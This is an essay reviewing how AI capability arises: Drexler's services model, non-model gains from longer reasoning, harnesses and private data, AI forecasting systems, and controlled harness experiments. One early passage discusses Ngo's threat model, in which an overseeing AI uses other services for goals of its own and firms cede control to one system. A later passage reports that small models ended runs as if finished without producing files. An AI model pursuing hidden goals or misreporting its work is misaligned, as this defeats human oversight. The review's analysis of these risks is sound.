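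Drexler accepted end-to-end training inside a service but doubted that it could produce general ability, because he could not see what the input, output and score would be for one system that had to drive, hold a conversation and do AI research. He also thought that training skills separately makes them more robust. For example, a system that learns only from roads will rarely see a child chase a ball, which it would see often if it also learned from playgrounds.

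His example of machines dividing their own work is a translation system from 2017. One component sent each sentence fragment to a few of thousands of small networks, which specialised during training without anyone assigning them subjects. This is good evidence that specialisation is useful, but it also supports Ngo, who did not object to specialised parts, but to people deciding what those parts should be.

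Limited services can also combine into something much like an agent. A planner that works for an hour and a program that carries out the next step are both limited, but a loop that joins them can pursue a goal for years. Ngo expects that using many services for unfamiliar tasks will require an overseer that understands the world broadly and makes very long-term plans, and that such an overseer might use the other services for goals of its own. He also expects firms to remove people who no longer add anything. If a chief executive cannot improve on an AI's strategic advice, the firm has no reason to keep the executive, and may end up with one combined system told to maximise shareholder value.

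Drexler concedes that there is no sharp line between services and agents and that the danger needs more study. According to Ngo, Drexler considers the shareholder-value case more relevant than other threats. He expects developers to notice and avoid combinations that behave strangely, which he thinks would be easier than controlling a machine that rewrites itself. He also expects senior people to keep making strategic decisions themselves. An AI that can make excellent decisions can instead offer leaders excellent options, and leaders can approve plans in advance that allow for fast responses. This may well be true of heads of government, but a small firm has less choice when its competitors have cut their management costs.

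### One general model in many roles

When Drexler wrote his report, recognising faces, playing Go and translating French each required a different kind of neural network, and he thought it would be surprising if one kind turned out to be best for all of them. A month after the report appeared, OpenAI published its paper on GPT-2, an early language model. By 2026, a few general models could translate, write programs, interpret images and answer medical questions. Predicting text turned out to be a single training task that covers many others, which Drexler had been unable to imagine.

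He revisited the model in 2023, after the release of GPT-4, and acknowledged that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services. He conceded that language models had significantly weakened his argument about the complexity of a general system, though not decisively. General agents now seemed easier to build than he had expected, and he thought someone would probably build them. But he still knew of no persuasive argument that a single powerful agent would be more valuable than a group of limited ones, and he thought his model fitted quite well in the abstract. Companies were adapting general models to particular jobs through further training and instructions, so generality had made specialised services easier to create.

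This lowers F in F/N + c, because setting up a new service can now take a page of instructions instead of a new network with its own training data. F is then the cost of writing and testing that page, so a service can be worth having even for a job that comes up ten times.

Much of the division of labour has appeared as well. A programmer can tell one copy of a model to plan, another to write code and a third to test it. In 2023 Drexler called this kind of organisation an "open agency", a group of AI workers that have limited tasks and are arranged in a way people can see and manage.

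Copies of one model are worse at checking each other than the varied systems Drexler had in mind in 2019. If two independent checkers each miss 10 per cent of errors, only 1 per cent will get past both. If the checkers are copies with the same blind spots, the full 10 per cent may get past both. Drexler proposed making the copies differ through training and instructions. Training can make them differ a good deal, but instructions alone cannot supply knowledge that the model lacks.

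Drexler also thought in 2023 that the automation of AI research was going roughly as he had expected. By then, developers were using language models to write training data for other models and to give some of the feedback used in training.

General models have also reduced the forecasting error that concerned Drexler. When every field needed its own network, AI could be years further along in law than in chemistry, and anyone waiting for one system to master both would be late to expect the effects in law. Now a single new model can bring improvements in many fields at once. Autonomy still comes later, because a company may rely on a model to write its programs long before it would let one run a department for a year. Forecasters who wait for that autonomy before expecting any effects from models that write programs will still be too late.

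## How an unchanged model becomes more capable

Only a few companies can afford to train a leading model, but anyone with access to one can often get better results from it without retraining it. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call these improvements non-model gains because they do not come from a better base model. The group, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, worries that pre-release safety tests will miss abilities that people bring out later.

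The gains fall into three types, depending on what the model's owner adds. Suppose a software company wants a model to find security flaws in a program. Letting the model work for ten hours instead of ten minutes would be an inference gain. Connecting it to a debugger, a program for examining other programs as they run, would be a systems gain. Giving it the company's private records of past flaws would be an asset gain. Most impressive results combine these types, since a model with a debugger also needs time to use it.

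"Unchanged" is slightly too strong, because Goemans and colleagues count fine-tuning for a narrow purpose as a systems gain, and this alters the model a little. They don't count the standard training that developers do before release.

### Longer reasoning

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each one. Writing out its reasoning before answering therefore lets it use more computation than answering at once. It can split the problem into steps, build on earlier results and go back when something does not fit. The computation a trained model uses to answer is called inference compute, as distinct from the computation used to train it.

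The step-by-step prompt helped GPT-3, but early models gained little from reasoning at much greater length. That changed in late 2024 with o1, which OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. Extra reasoning can now make up for a weaker model, within limits. Goemans and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

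The broadest recent measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave models far more tokens than usual and let them submit more than one answer. Five of their benchmarks allow a comparison with the budgets that other testers typically use:

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
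|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

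The low figures for the two software benchmarks are weak evidence of a limit, because testers already used large budgets and the new ones were less than twice as big. HealthBench's budget, by contrast, grew more than 600-fold, and its scores barely moved. One possible reason is that a model can test a mathematical idea by running a program, but if it lacks a fact about a drug's side effects, longer reasoning will not supply it. McFadyen and colleagues add that the grading or their simple harness could also be responsible. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain too, because it is based on only twelve problems and varied widely between models.

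Newer models made better use of large budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest of the six models stopped improving early as the budget grew, while the later ones generally kept improving. A tester who uses only a small budget will therefore underrate new models more than old ones and underestimate the rate of progress.

The main drawback is cost. Scores tend to rise by a similar amount each time computation is multiplied by the same factor, so if going from 1 million to 10 million tokens adds 12 points, adding another 12 may mean going to 100 million. Sometimes it is unclear whether the extra spending helped. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose machine-learning experiments, compared Claude Opus 5.0 at its maximum reasoning setting with a set-up that made it reason even more. The second set-up used experimental computation 1.38 times as efficiently and raised the total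 cost by 53 per cent. But the 95 per cent confidence interval for the efficiency ratio ran from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra reasoning may have made no difference.

Long runs also waste a lot of computation. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied research and engineering tasks on which models work for hours. The average score rose from 38.3 to 44.9 between early and late stages of the runs, but the share of models still improving on a given task fell from 83 to 48 per cent. A rule for abandoning unpromising runs would have saved about a third of the time and lowered the score by only 2 to 3 per cent.

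### Many attempts

An owner can also spend the computation on separate attempts at the same problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model answers a question correctly 10 per cent of the time, 20 attempts will include at least one correct answer 88 per cent of the time. But most of the 20 answers will be wrong, and one picked at random is still right only 10 per cent of the time. The extra attempts help only if a person or program can recognise the right answer.

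A computer can check a formal proof very reliably, but most checks are less reliable. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and 5 per cent of the wrong ones. If 100 out of 1,000 attempts are right, it would accept those 100 and 45 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right 69 per cent of the time. Choosing an accepted answer from twenty attempts would give a right answer about 66 per cent of the time, and no number of attempts would raise this above 69 per cent.

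Taking the most common answer needs no checker, but it fails if the model gives a particular wrong answer more often than the right one. If it gives the right answer 10 per cent of the time and one wrong answer 30 per cent of the time, sampling more answers only makes the wrong one more likely to be chosen.

Experiments show the same difference. According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), the share of unsolved tasks keeps falling with more attempts when a perfect checker picks the answer, but the gains level off with majority voting or when another model picks the answer it rates highest. Even with a perfect checker, progress across a set of tasks is slower than the formula for one task predicts, because the easy tasks are solved first. In the extreme case, a 10 per cent success rate could mean that the model always solves a tenth of the tasks and never solves the rest, so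 more attempts would not help.

McFadyen and colleagues measured how much recognising the right answer matters. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models submit again raised scores by 25.2 points when the software showed whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when it did not. Even the lower figure overstates how well the models would serve a user, because it counts a question as solved if any submitted answer was correct, and the user would have to know which one.

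Splitting a fixed budget into ten shorter attempts raised the share of HealthBench conversations with at least one good answer from 50 to 78 per cent, but a patient with ten pieces of medical advice may have no way to pick the best. On FrontierMath, the corresponding share rose only from 62.5 to 65.3 per cent, and three of the newest models did better with a single long attempt.

### Tools, instructions and memory

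Systems gains come from the harness, the software around the model. The harness can give the model a calculator to avoid slips in long calculations and a search engine to look up what has happened since its training ended. A file of notes lets the model continue a job too long to fit in its context window, and a program that runs its code and returns the error messages helps it fix mistakes. The harness can also divide the work among several copies of the model.

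Google's Big Sleep, for example, gave a language model a debugger and a tool for browsing code. In 2024 it became the first such agent to find a "zero-day", a security flaw unknown to the software's makers.

A good harness often contains knowledge about the task. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), strong models built harnesses for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini. The techniques associated with the biggest improvements built the task's structure into the software, for instance by having an ordinary program solve the part that follows fixed rules. This limits how far the gain carries over, because a harness written for one kind of logic puzzle may not help with another kind, let alone with an unrelated task such as reviewing a contract.

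Building a harness takes skill and a lot of testing, but it costs far less than training a model, and anyone can copy a published design. Goemans and colleagues expect simple additions, such as standard prompts, to matter less as models improve, because a better model does the same thing without being told. Complicated harnesses may matter more, since a model has to be fairly capable before it can use twenty tools over several hours without losing track.

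It is hard to tell how much of a systems gain comes from the design itself. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), researchers had OpenAI's coding agent Codex stop and report any difficulty before carrying on. It scored better on a set of puzzle games but used more tokens in every comparison. The reports may have helped by making the model think more, in which case some of the systems gain was really an inference gain.

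### Private data and equipment

Asset gains come from resources that the model's developer and testers lack, such as classified documents, unpublished results, laboratory equipment or rare expertise. For example, a model cannot work out by reasoning alone which compounds a drug company tried and abandoned ten years ago, but the company can give it the records.

The owner has to acquire the asset, keep it secret and put it into a form the model can use. The asset helps only with questions it is relevant to, and unlike a harness, it does not spread freely. This gain is also the least well measured of the three, because outsiders cannot run tests with data they are not allowed to see. Goemans and colleagues say its size is very hard to estimate.

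### Compute-equivalent gain

Ten more points on a mathematics test and ten more on a medical one are not the same improvement. To compare them, researchers ask how much more computation a developer would have had to spend on training to get the same result. Let P(C) be a model's performance when its developer trains it with computation C, and suppose an enhancement raises that performance to P′. If C′ is the training computation that would reach P′ without the enhancement, then

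compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

If scores on a hypothetical test rise by 10 points for every tenfold increase in training computation, an enhancement that adds 7 points has a compute-equivalent gain of 10^(7/10), or about 5. If scores rose by only 5 points per tenfold increase, the same enhancement would have a gain of 10^(7/5), or about 25. A very large compute-equivalent gain can therefore mean that the enhancement is powerful, or that extra training computation does little to raise scores on that test.

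Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, introduced the measure for this purpose and applied it to the enhancements of the day. They found five types:

| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other programs | More than 20 on facts, mathematics and dates; none on translation | About 0.1% of training computation |
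| Prompting | Asking for step-by-step reasoning | More than 9 on many benchmarks | Up to 10 times the inference compute |
| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that explores and tests alternative solutions | More than 10 on a programming benchmark | About 80 times the inference compute |
| Choosing solutions | A second model that rates 100 attempts | More than 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% of training computation, and 200 times the inference compute |
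| Data | Fine-tuning a small model on a larger one's explanations | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | About 2.5% of training computation |

Most of the enhancements improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training computation would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training.

For example, Davidson and colleagues estimated Toolformer's gain as at least 20 because it beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks, and GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train. They based all their estimates on results that other researchers had published, often with only one larger model for comparison, and did not have much confidence in any single estimate.

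The factors also depend heavily on the task. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned to follow instructions, had a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions and no gain on many other language tests. Goemans and colleagues cite this research for the claim that specialised data can be worth a thousandfold increase in computation, but factors that large apply to only a few tests, and we can infer little from them about what secret data would do. Some enhancements have no factor at all, because they let a model do things that a bare language model of any size cannot. For example, an agent that controls laboratory equipment can synthesise a chemical.

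The factors for two enhancements can be multiplied together only if the enhancements correct different mistakes. On the invented test, two such enhancements that each add 7 points, a factor of 5, would together add 14 points, a factor of 25. If a calculator and step-by-step reasoning both correct the same slips in arithmetic, using both still adds only 7 points, a factor of 5. Davidson and colleagues left open how much the enhancements they studied would add in combination.

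A factor measured on one model may not hold for models of other sizes. Step-by-step prompting usually helped larger models more, though Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains from it in some more recent ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which is about improvements in training, therefore treats the gain as a function of computation, so a single multiplier describes the gain at only one amount of computation.

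A newer estimate, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, compares the reasoning model o1 with its likely predecessor, GPT-4o. GPT-4o would have needed about nine times its training computation to match o1 on a set of PhD-level science questions. Similar comparisons, including one between two Claude models, gave factors from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10. Reasoning models showed essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI looked at.

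Only part of that factor came without changing the model, because developers had also trained these models further to reason. Epoch AI attributes roughly half the improvement to this training and half to longer thinking. Since the two effects multiply, an even split of a tenfold gain would be about threefold each. Epoch AI calls its estimates highly uncertain because it had few models to compare and had to guess which base model each reasoning model came from.

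### AI forecasting systems

Systems that predict world events use all three kinds of gain. Most combine a general model with a harness that takes it through a long research process. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander asked one, built by the startup FutureSearch, how likely Americans were to catch half as many colds by 2040. Within two minutes it had started three subagents, which are copies of the model with separate research tasks, and read 16 websites. After five minutes it answered 7 per cent and cited 212 sources, at a cost of $8. A rival system gave 8.8 per cent, and a human superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record of predicting events, gave 5 to 10 per cent. Nobody can check these forecasts until 2040, but a team of people would have taken weeks and charged thousands of dollars to produce one.

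Tournaments on the forecasting website Metaculus give better evidence, because the questions resolve within months. Metaculus enters its own simple bots, which each search for news, give a model the same 30-line prompt five times and combine the answers. Other entrants build whatever harness they like. The winner in spring 2026 ran several research services at once and had a model read screenshots of the web pages that would settle each question.

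The gain from the harness is clearest when comparing bots that use the same model. In autumn 2025, the five best elaborate bots running GPT-5 beat the simple GPT-5 bot by 5 to 11 points per question. New models were adding about 0.9 points a month, so that lead equaled roughly 6 to 12 months of progress, and *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) estimates about nine months. The estimate is probably a little high, because choosing the top five after the tournament favors bots that were lucky.

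Longer reasoning helped as well. *FutureEval Spring Results* reports on eight pairs of bots that differed only in how much the model reasoned, and the bot that reasoned more scored higher in every pair. With GPT-5.1, more reasoning raised the score from 4.6 to 11.3 points. Prize-winning bots in autumn 2025 called a model about 28 times per question, compared with 7 for the others, though their makers may also have been more careful in other ways.

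Nobody can check a forecast before the event the way a proof checker checks a proof, so builders combine several forecasts, usually by taking the median, instead of choosing one. This cancels some random errors but leaves any mistake that most of the forecasts share, and weak forecasts can make the result worse. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the combined forecast of the ten best bots finished 0.26 points behind a team of ten professional human forecasters, a difference that chance could easily explain, while the combined forecast of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind.

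Builders also correct the bot's final forecast. If events that a bot gives an 80 per cent chance happen only 70 per cent of the time, a short formula can adjust its future forecasts. Many successful bots keep their forecasts within set limits, because one very confident mistake can wipe out a season's gains.

Access to more data can make an unchanged model more capable. The British startup Mantic gives its system paywalled data, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. How much this data helps is unclear, because Mantic's system also differs from its rivals in other ways.

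With these additions, general models have roughly caught up with the best human forecasters. In September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found in July that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark, although the human forecasts dated from 2024 or earlier.

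Part of that benchmark uses questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and gives forecasters the current market price. Dominus (2026) objects in *The Copier Line* that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had clearly beaten the price they were given, so a system could score well on these questions mostly by repeating that price. The objection applies equally to the superforecasters. It does not affect the Metaculus results against professionals, because the bots could not see the professionals' forecasts.

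The systems are less reliable on conditional questions, such as what would happen to crime if a city cut its police budget. These are the questions an owner most needs answered when seeking advice on a decision. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on them about a year ago, and that experts still thought the systems were worse than top superforecasters in November 2026.

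### Whether the base model sets the ceiling

These additions may only help a model that is already good. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that many of the best-known systems gains, including Big Sleep, involved models at or near the frontier. The forecasting tournaments support this. For the first year, the choice of model mattered most, and simple bots with the newest models finished near the top. Elaborate harnesses stood out only once nearly everyone was using a leading model, and better prompts alone could not raise a weaker model to the same level.

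Goemans and colleagues reply that gains from outside the model still change who can do what. Even if the most capable system always needs the newest model, more inference compute and a good harness let people with cheaper models do things that recently required the best one. Seven of the top ten bot makers in the spring tournament were hobbyists. The reply is a good answer for governments worried about misuse, but Goemans and colleagues largely concede that the highest level of ability still depends on the base model.

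Some evidence suggests that a harness can also raise that level. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) describes attempts to train a model to do by itself what another model did with a harness. Models of the same size always fell short. The paper also gives a mathematical reason. If a conjecture in complexity theory is true, a model that reasons only briefly cannot carry out some searches that a harness can complete by calling it repeatedly.

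Larger models and longer reasoning narrowed the gap, and sometimes closed it. The same seems to be happening in forecasting, where Astral Codex Ten put general models only about six months behind the specialised systems in November 2026. Those systems will stay ahead only if their builders keep improving them or move them to each new model.

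## How much the software around a model changes its results

The forecasting tournaments suggested that a good harness can be worth several months of model progress, but the entrants also differed in the data they had and the care they took. Researchers can isolate the harness's effect with a controlled experiment, in which they give one model the same tasks in two or more harnesses and compare the scores. If the model scores higher in one harness, tests that used only the other underestimated what it could already do. Such experiments measure the part of the elicitation gap that existing harnesses can close. Several appeared in 2026, and their results seem at first to contradict each other.

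### Telling a harness effect from chance

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model in the same harness rarely solves exactly the same tasks twice. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, cite a study in which ten identical runs of one set-up differed by up to 6 points on SWE-bench Verified, a test of how well AI systems repair faults in real programs. Researchers who run each harness only once can easily mistake a lucky run for a better harness.

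Liu and Han reran unchanged set-ups as a baseline and counted the share of tasks that the model solved in one run and failed in the other. If a new harness changes no more outcomes than a rerun does, there is little evidence that the harness mattered.

The number of tasks also limits what an experiment can detect. On 45 hard tasks, two runs typically disagreed on about six, and only those six could favour one harness over the other. If the harnesses were equally good, each of the six would be a coin toss, and all of them would favour the same harness with probability

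2 × (1/2)⁶ = 1/32, or about 3 per cent

Even if one side won every comparison, the result would only just meet the usual 5 per cent standard for statistical significance. Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks would detect a 13-point difference about half the time, while one with 445 tasks would detect a 5-point difference four times in five.

### Large differences

The biggest effects come from public leaderboards. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice between leading models. They cite the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tested models on a reduced version of SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68 per cent of the tasks in SWE-agent, a harness for software repair, but 34 per cent in a general-purpose one. GPT-5's score fell from 46 to 12 per cent,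 and o4-mini's fell by nearly 48 percentage points.

Zhang and colleagues also ran their own experiment, testing every combination of three models and three harnesses twice on 100 tasks. The minimal harness could not retry after a tool failed or shorten a long history. The full harness checked each step and could go back to an earlier state. Moving from the minimal to the full harness raised scores by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one harness moved them by 2.5 to 5 points.

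However, the comparison used three models that ranked close together on a coding leaderboard, and its minimal harness lacked features that most products have. The result shows that a poor harness can reduce performance by more than the difference between near-equal models, but not that harnesses generally matter more than models.

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, published predictions and an analysis plan before collecting any data, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering result afterwards. GAIA is a set of questions that require searching the web, reading files and combining the information. Starace used 53 easier questions (Level 1) and 86 harder ones (Level 2), with three attempts at each. The study compared three harnesses, meaning the software around the model. The simplest, ReAct, lets the model alternate between thinking and acting. The second divides the work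 between a planner, an actor and a rater that can send it back. The third has the model write a complete plan and then carry it out.

These are the percentages of correct answers at Level 2, leaving out runs that a software defect ended:

| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Plan, then execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 |
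| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 |

Changing the harness raised Opus's score by 28 points, the largest effect in the experiment. If the runs lost to the defect count as wrong answers, the gain is 14 points. The defect occurred in runs where the software had already dropped earlier web requests to save space. These were probably long runs on harder questions, so the true gain may well be between 14 and 28 points.

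ReAct also gave the model a web browser to operate, while the other two harnesses gave it a search tool and a text editor. The harnesses in the last two columns had the same tools, so tools can't explain the difference between their scores, which was 1 point for Opus and 26 points for Haiku, the weakest model. Much of Opus's gain may therefore have come from better web tools, and little from how the harness divided the work.

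Starace also switched off the models' built-in reasoning to save money. A harness that makes a model plan probably adds less when the model already plans by itself, so the gains might be smaller in normal use.

### Small differences

Liu and Han compared three harnesses that programmers use. Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode give the model long instructions and separate tools for searching and editing files, while mini-SWE-agent gives it only a command line. The researchers tested seven models in each harness on the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

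Rerunning the same harness and switching to another harness each changed the outcome of 13 per cent of these tasks. Switching to another model changed 26 per cent. Four of the models also attempted 445 easier tasks. On those tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average, and eight of the twelve comparisons between two harnesses running the same model ruled out a difference of more than 5 points.

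The exceptions depended on the model. OpenCode trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, a small Chinese model, but led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The deficit with Qwen seems to have arisen because Claude Code prompted the model to continue when a response reached the maximum length, and OpenCode didn't. OpenCode lost 33 tasks in runs that ended this way.

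*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in three harnesses on 642 software tasks. The gap between the best and worst harness was 0.9 points for one model, 1.7 for another and 7.5 for the third, Inkling. The task explained 32 per cent of the variance in success, the model 2.7 per cent and the harness 0.3 per cent. Most of the rest was variation between runs on particular tasks.

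The figure of 0.3 per cent understates the harness's importance, because variance depends on the square of a difference. If one harness solved 50 per cent of tasks and another solved 60, the difference would explain only 1 per cent of the variance in individual outcomes. In this experiment the three harnesses averaged between 92.2 and 95.2 per cent, a range of 3 points, and the three models between 88.5 and 97.1, a range of almost 9. The harness effect was therefore about a third as large as the model effect, although its share of the variance was only a ninth as large. Scores this high also leave little room for a harness to help, since a model that already solves 96 per cent of the tasks can gain at most 4 points.

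### Why the studies disagree

Very large differences often come from a harness that doesn't work properly with the model or the test. Liu and Han cite a comparison in which the same model, in the same harness, solved 19.1 per cent of tasks with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4 per cent with a complete one.

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides a harness's work into six jobs: presenting observations, choosing what stays in the model's context, running the control loop, carrying out actions, storing progress, and checking results. A fault in any of them can waste most of a model's ability.

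The effect is clearest in small models. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, ran four models that fit on a home graphics card in five harnesses, on 18 tasks that each required the model to produce files. On a scale from 0 to 1, each model's scores in its best and worst harnesses differed by between 0.56 and 0.82. Of the 357 usable runs, 127 produced none of the required files, and 85 of those still ended normally, as if the work were finished.

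In one case, the smallest model tried to list a folder's contents with a command that failed. It issued the command 274 times, almost always in identical form, until its context was full. The same model scored 0.79 on the same task in another harness, Mingbird, because the software blocked the repeated call and cleared the context. Wang and Huang built Mingbird themselves, and it came first with every model, so an independent comparison would be useful. But the repeated command shows how a model can score zero on a task it is able to do.

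The studies also report different quantities. The most striking gap on a leaderboard is the largest of many, whereas Liu and Han's 0.2 points is an average over models. Averaging obscures the gains an owner could get by choosing the right harness for a particular model. The largest gap overstates the harness's effect, because the distance between best and worst grows with the number of harnesses even if they are all equally good. If repeated runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best and worst of three identical harnesses will differ by about 2.5 points on average, and the best and worst of ten by about 4.6.

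The kind of task matters too. In most software-repair tasks, the model finds a fault, changes a few files and runs some tests, which a command line is enough for. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, also used ProgramBench, where the model has to write a whole program that behaves like an existing one. Starting from mini-SWE-agent, they added one component at a time and measured the change in score on 200 programs:

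| Component added | Qwen3.7-Max (points) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for reading, writing and finding files | +4.6 | +3.5 |
| Subagents designed for this kind of task | +5.9 | +4.5 |
| Compression of the earlier history | −4.9 | −3.9 |
| All components together | +7.4 | +6.2 |
| Claude Code, for comparison | +9.5 | +7.6 |

The full set of components, which also included planning, general-purpose subagents and written guidance, helped partly by changing how the model studied the original program. When Qwen3.7-Max rebuilt jq, a data-processing tool, in mini-SWE-agent, it ran the original 133 times without covering its main functions, and its version passed 25 per cent of the tests. With all the components, it ran the original 43 times and its version passed 68 per cent. For a calendar program, the model looked at the original 3 times before writing code in mini-SWE-agent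 and 45 times with all the components, and the share of tests passed rose from 62 to 75 per cent.

Adding software can make results worse, as the losses from compression show. Zhang and colleagues mention that when the software company Vercel cut its agent's tools from 15 to 2, the agent's success rate rose from 80 to 100 per cent.

Together, the experiments suggest that switching between competent harnesses usually changes a strong model's score by less than 5 points on ordinary software repair, and that a full-featured harness adds about 6 to 10 points when the model must build a whole program. Gaps of 30 points or more mostly indicate a harness that is broken or badly suited to the job. These figures exclude gains from tuning a harness to one task. In a study that Zhang and colleagues cite, automatically redesigning the harness raised GPT-5.4's score on a command-line test from 69.7 to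 77.0 per cent, though a harness tuned to a benchmark may help less with other tasks.

Harnesses with similar scores can differ greatly in cost. With the model GLM-5.3-Flash, Liu and Han found that each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode, with no detectable difference in how many tasks the model solved. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, compared with 800 in mini-SWE-agent. A harness that sends less with each step can still use more tokens overall if the model needs more steps. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps per task, compared with 104 in Claude Code, and used the most tokens of the three harnesses.

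The software around a model also affects how much the model can do on a fixed budget. Dan and colleagues found that Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in the mini-SWE-agent harness and 1.3 million in another harness, Pi. The same budget would therefore cover roughly twice as many attempts in Pi, which helps whenever a test can pick out the right answer.

### Whether better models gain less

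If strong models need less help from their harnesses, the elicitation gap should shrink as models improve, and tests should become more accurate by themselves. Several results on software repair suggest this. Hu and colleagues report that with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the OpenHands harness solved 13.6 percentage points more of SWE-bench Verified than mini-SWE-agent did. With the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet, the difference was 5.5 points. It shrank partly because the stronger model left fewer failures for a better harness to correct, but OpenHands also corrected a smaller share of mini-SWE-agent's failures, about 16 per cent instead of 29.

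One experiment compared two harnesses, OpenCode and the simpler mini-SWE-agent, on 300 repair tasks. OpenCode's lead fell from 6 percentage points with the weakest of five Qwen models to 2.7 with the strongest. This is limited evidence that the harness matters less for stronger models, because each pairing of model and harness ran only once and the change amounts to ten tasks. Among five DeepSeek models, OpenCode helped the weakest very little, the middle ones more, and the strongest by only 0.6 points. A very weak model may be unable to use a complicated harness.

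Liu and Han's tests of Claude Opus 5 fit the same pattern. They removed Claude Code's file-editing tools, then its command line, and then switched to a Claude Code release from a year earlier. Each time, the model's score on the 45 hard tasks stayed within one task of the original.

On open-ended work, Hu and colleagues found the reverse. OpenCode consistently helped only the newest models on ProgramBench, while weaker ones could not make use of it. The pattern was similar on GitTaskBench, where the model has to use existing code to complete a practical job. They used small samples, of 70 and 54 tasks respectively, and again ran them only once.

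Starace had predicted that better models would gain less from a good harness. This held on the easier GAIA questions, where Haiku gained 25 points, Sonnet 13 and Opus 3, but on the harder questions the gains were 26, 22 and 28. Starace suggests that a poor harness may leave more of a strong model's ability unused on hard questions, or that the easy questions may have been too easy for Opus to show a difference.

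The prediction fits the results better if we compare only the two harnesses that shared the same tools. At Level 2 they differed by 26 points for Haiku, 3.5 for Sonnet and 1 for Opus, so among these three models the stronger ones were less sensitive to how the harness organised the work. Opus's large gain depends on the comparison with ReAct, which used different web tools. Both results may arise because strong models can do their own planning but still need good tools, such as ones that can open the web pages they need to read.

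The trend also depends on how researchers measure it. In Wang and Huang's experiment, Mingbird's lead over its strongest rival fell from 0.46 with the smallest model to 0.07 with the largest, which suggests that harnesses matter less as models grow. But the gap between the best and worst harnesses grew from 0.65 to 0.78, which suggests the opposite. Mingbird's lead shrank because it was close to a perfect score and its rivals caught up. The gap stayed large because one harness required a reply format that most of the models could not follow, so it scored badly at nearly every model size. Wang and Huang conclude that they cannot tell from their data whether harnesses matter less for larger models.

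Zhang and colleagues argue that better models will not close the gap, and note that Anthropic has redesigned Claude Code's components as its models improved instead of removing them. This continued redesign shows that developers expect some benefit, but it doesn't show how large the benefit is. Liu and Han cite a study in which 35 successive releases of one harness brought no significant improvement with the same model, while the harness's token use nearly doubled.

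Based on the evidence as a whole, I think the gap in results due to the software around a model will most likely close on each kind of task as models master it, then reopen on the harder tasks people try next.

### Why a failed test proves little

A model that solves a task fairly has the ability to do it, but one that fails may lack the ability or may have been held back by a poor harness, too small a budget or unclear instructions. A test score is therefore usually a lower bound on what the model can do. Starace notes that METR describes its time horizons this way and spent two to three weeks of engineering time tuning harnesses for two models and less on the others. Starace also cites a forecasting study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33 per cent of SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation effort and 62.2 per cent with a lot.

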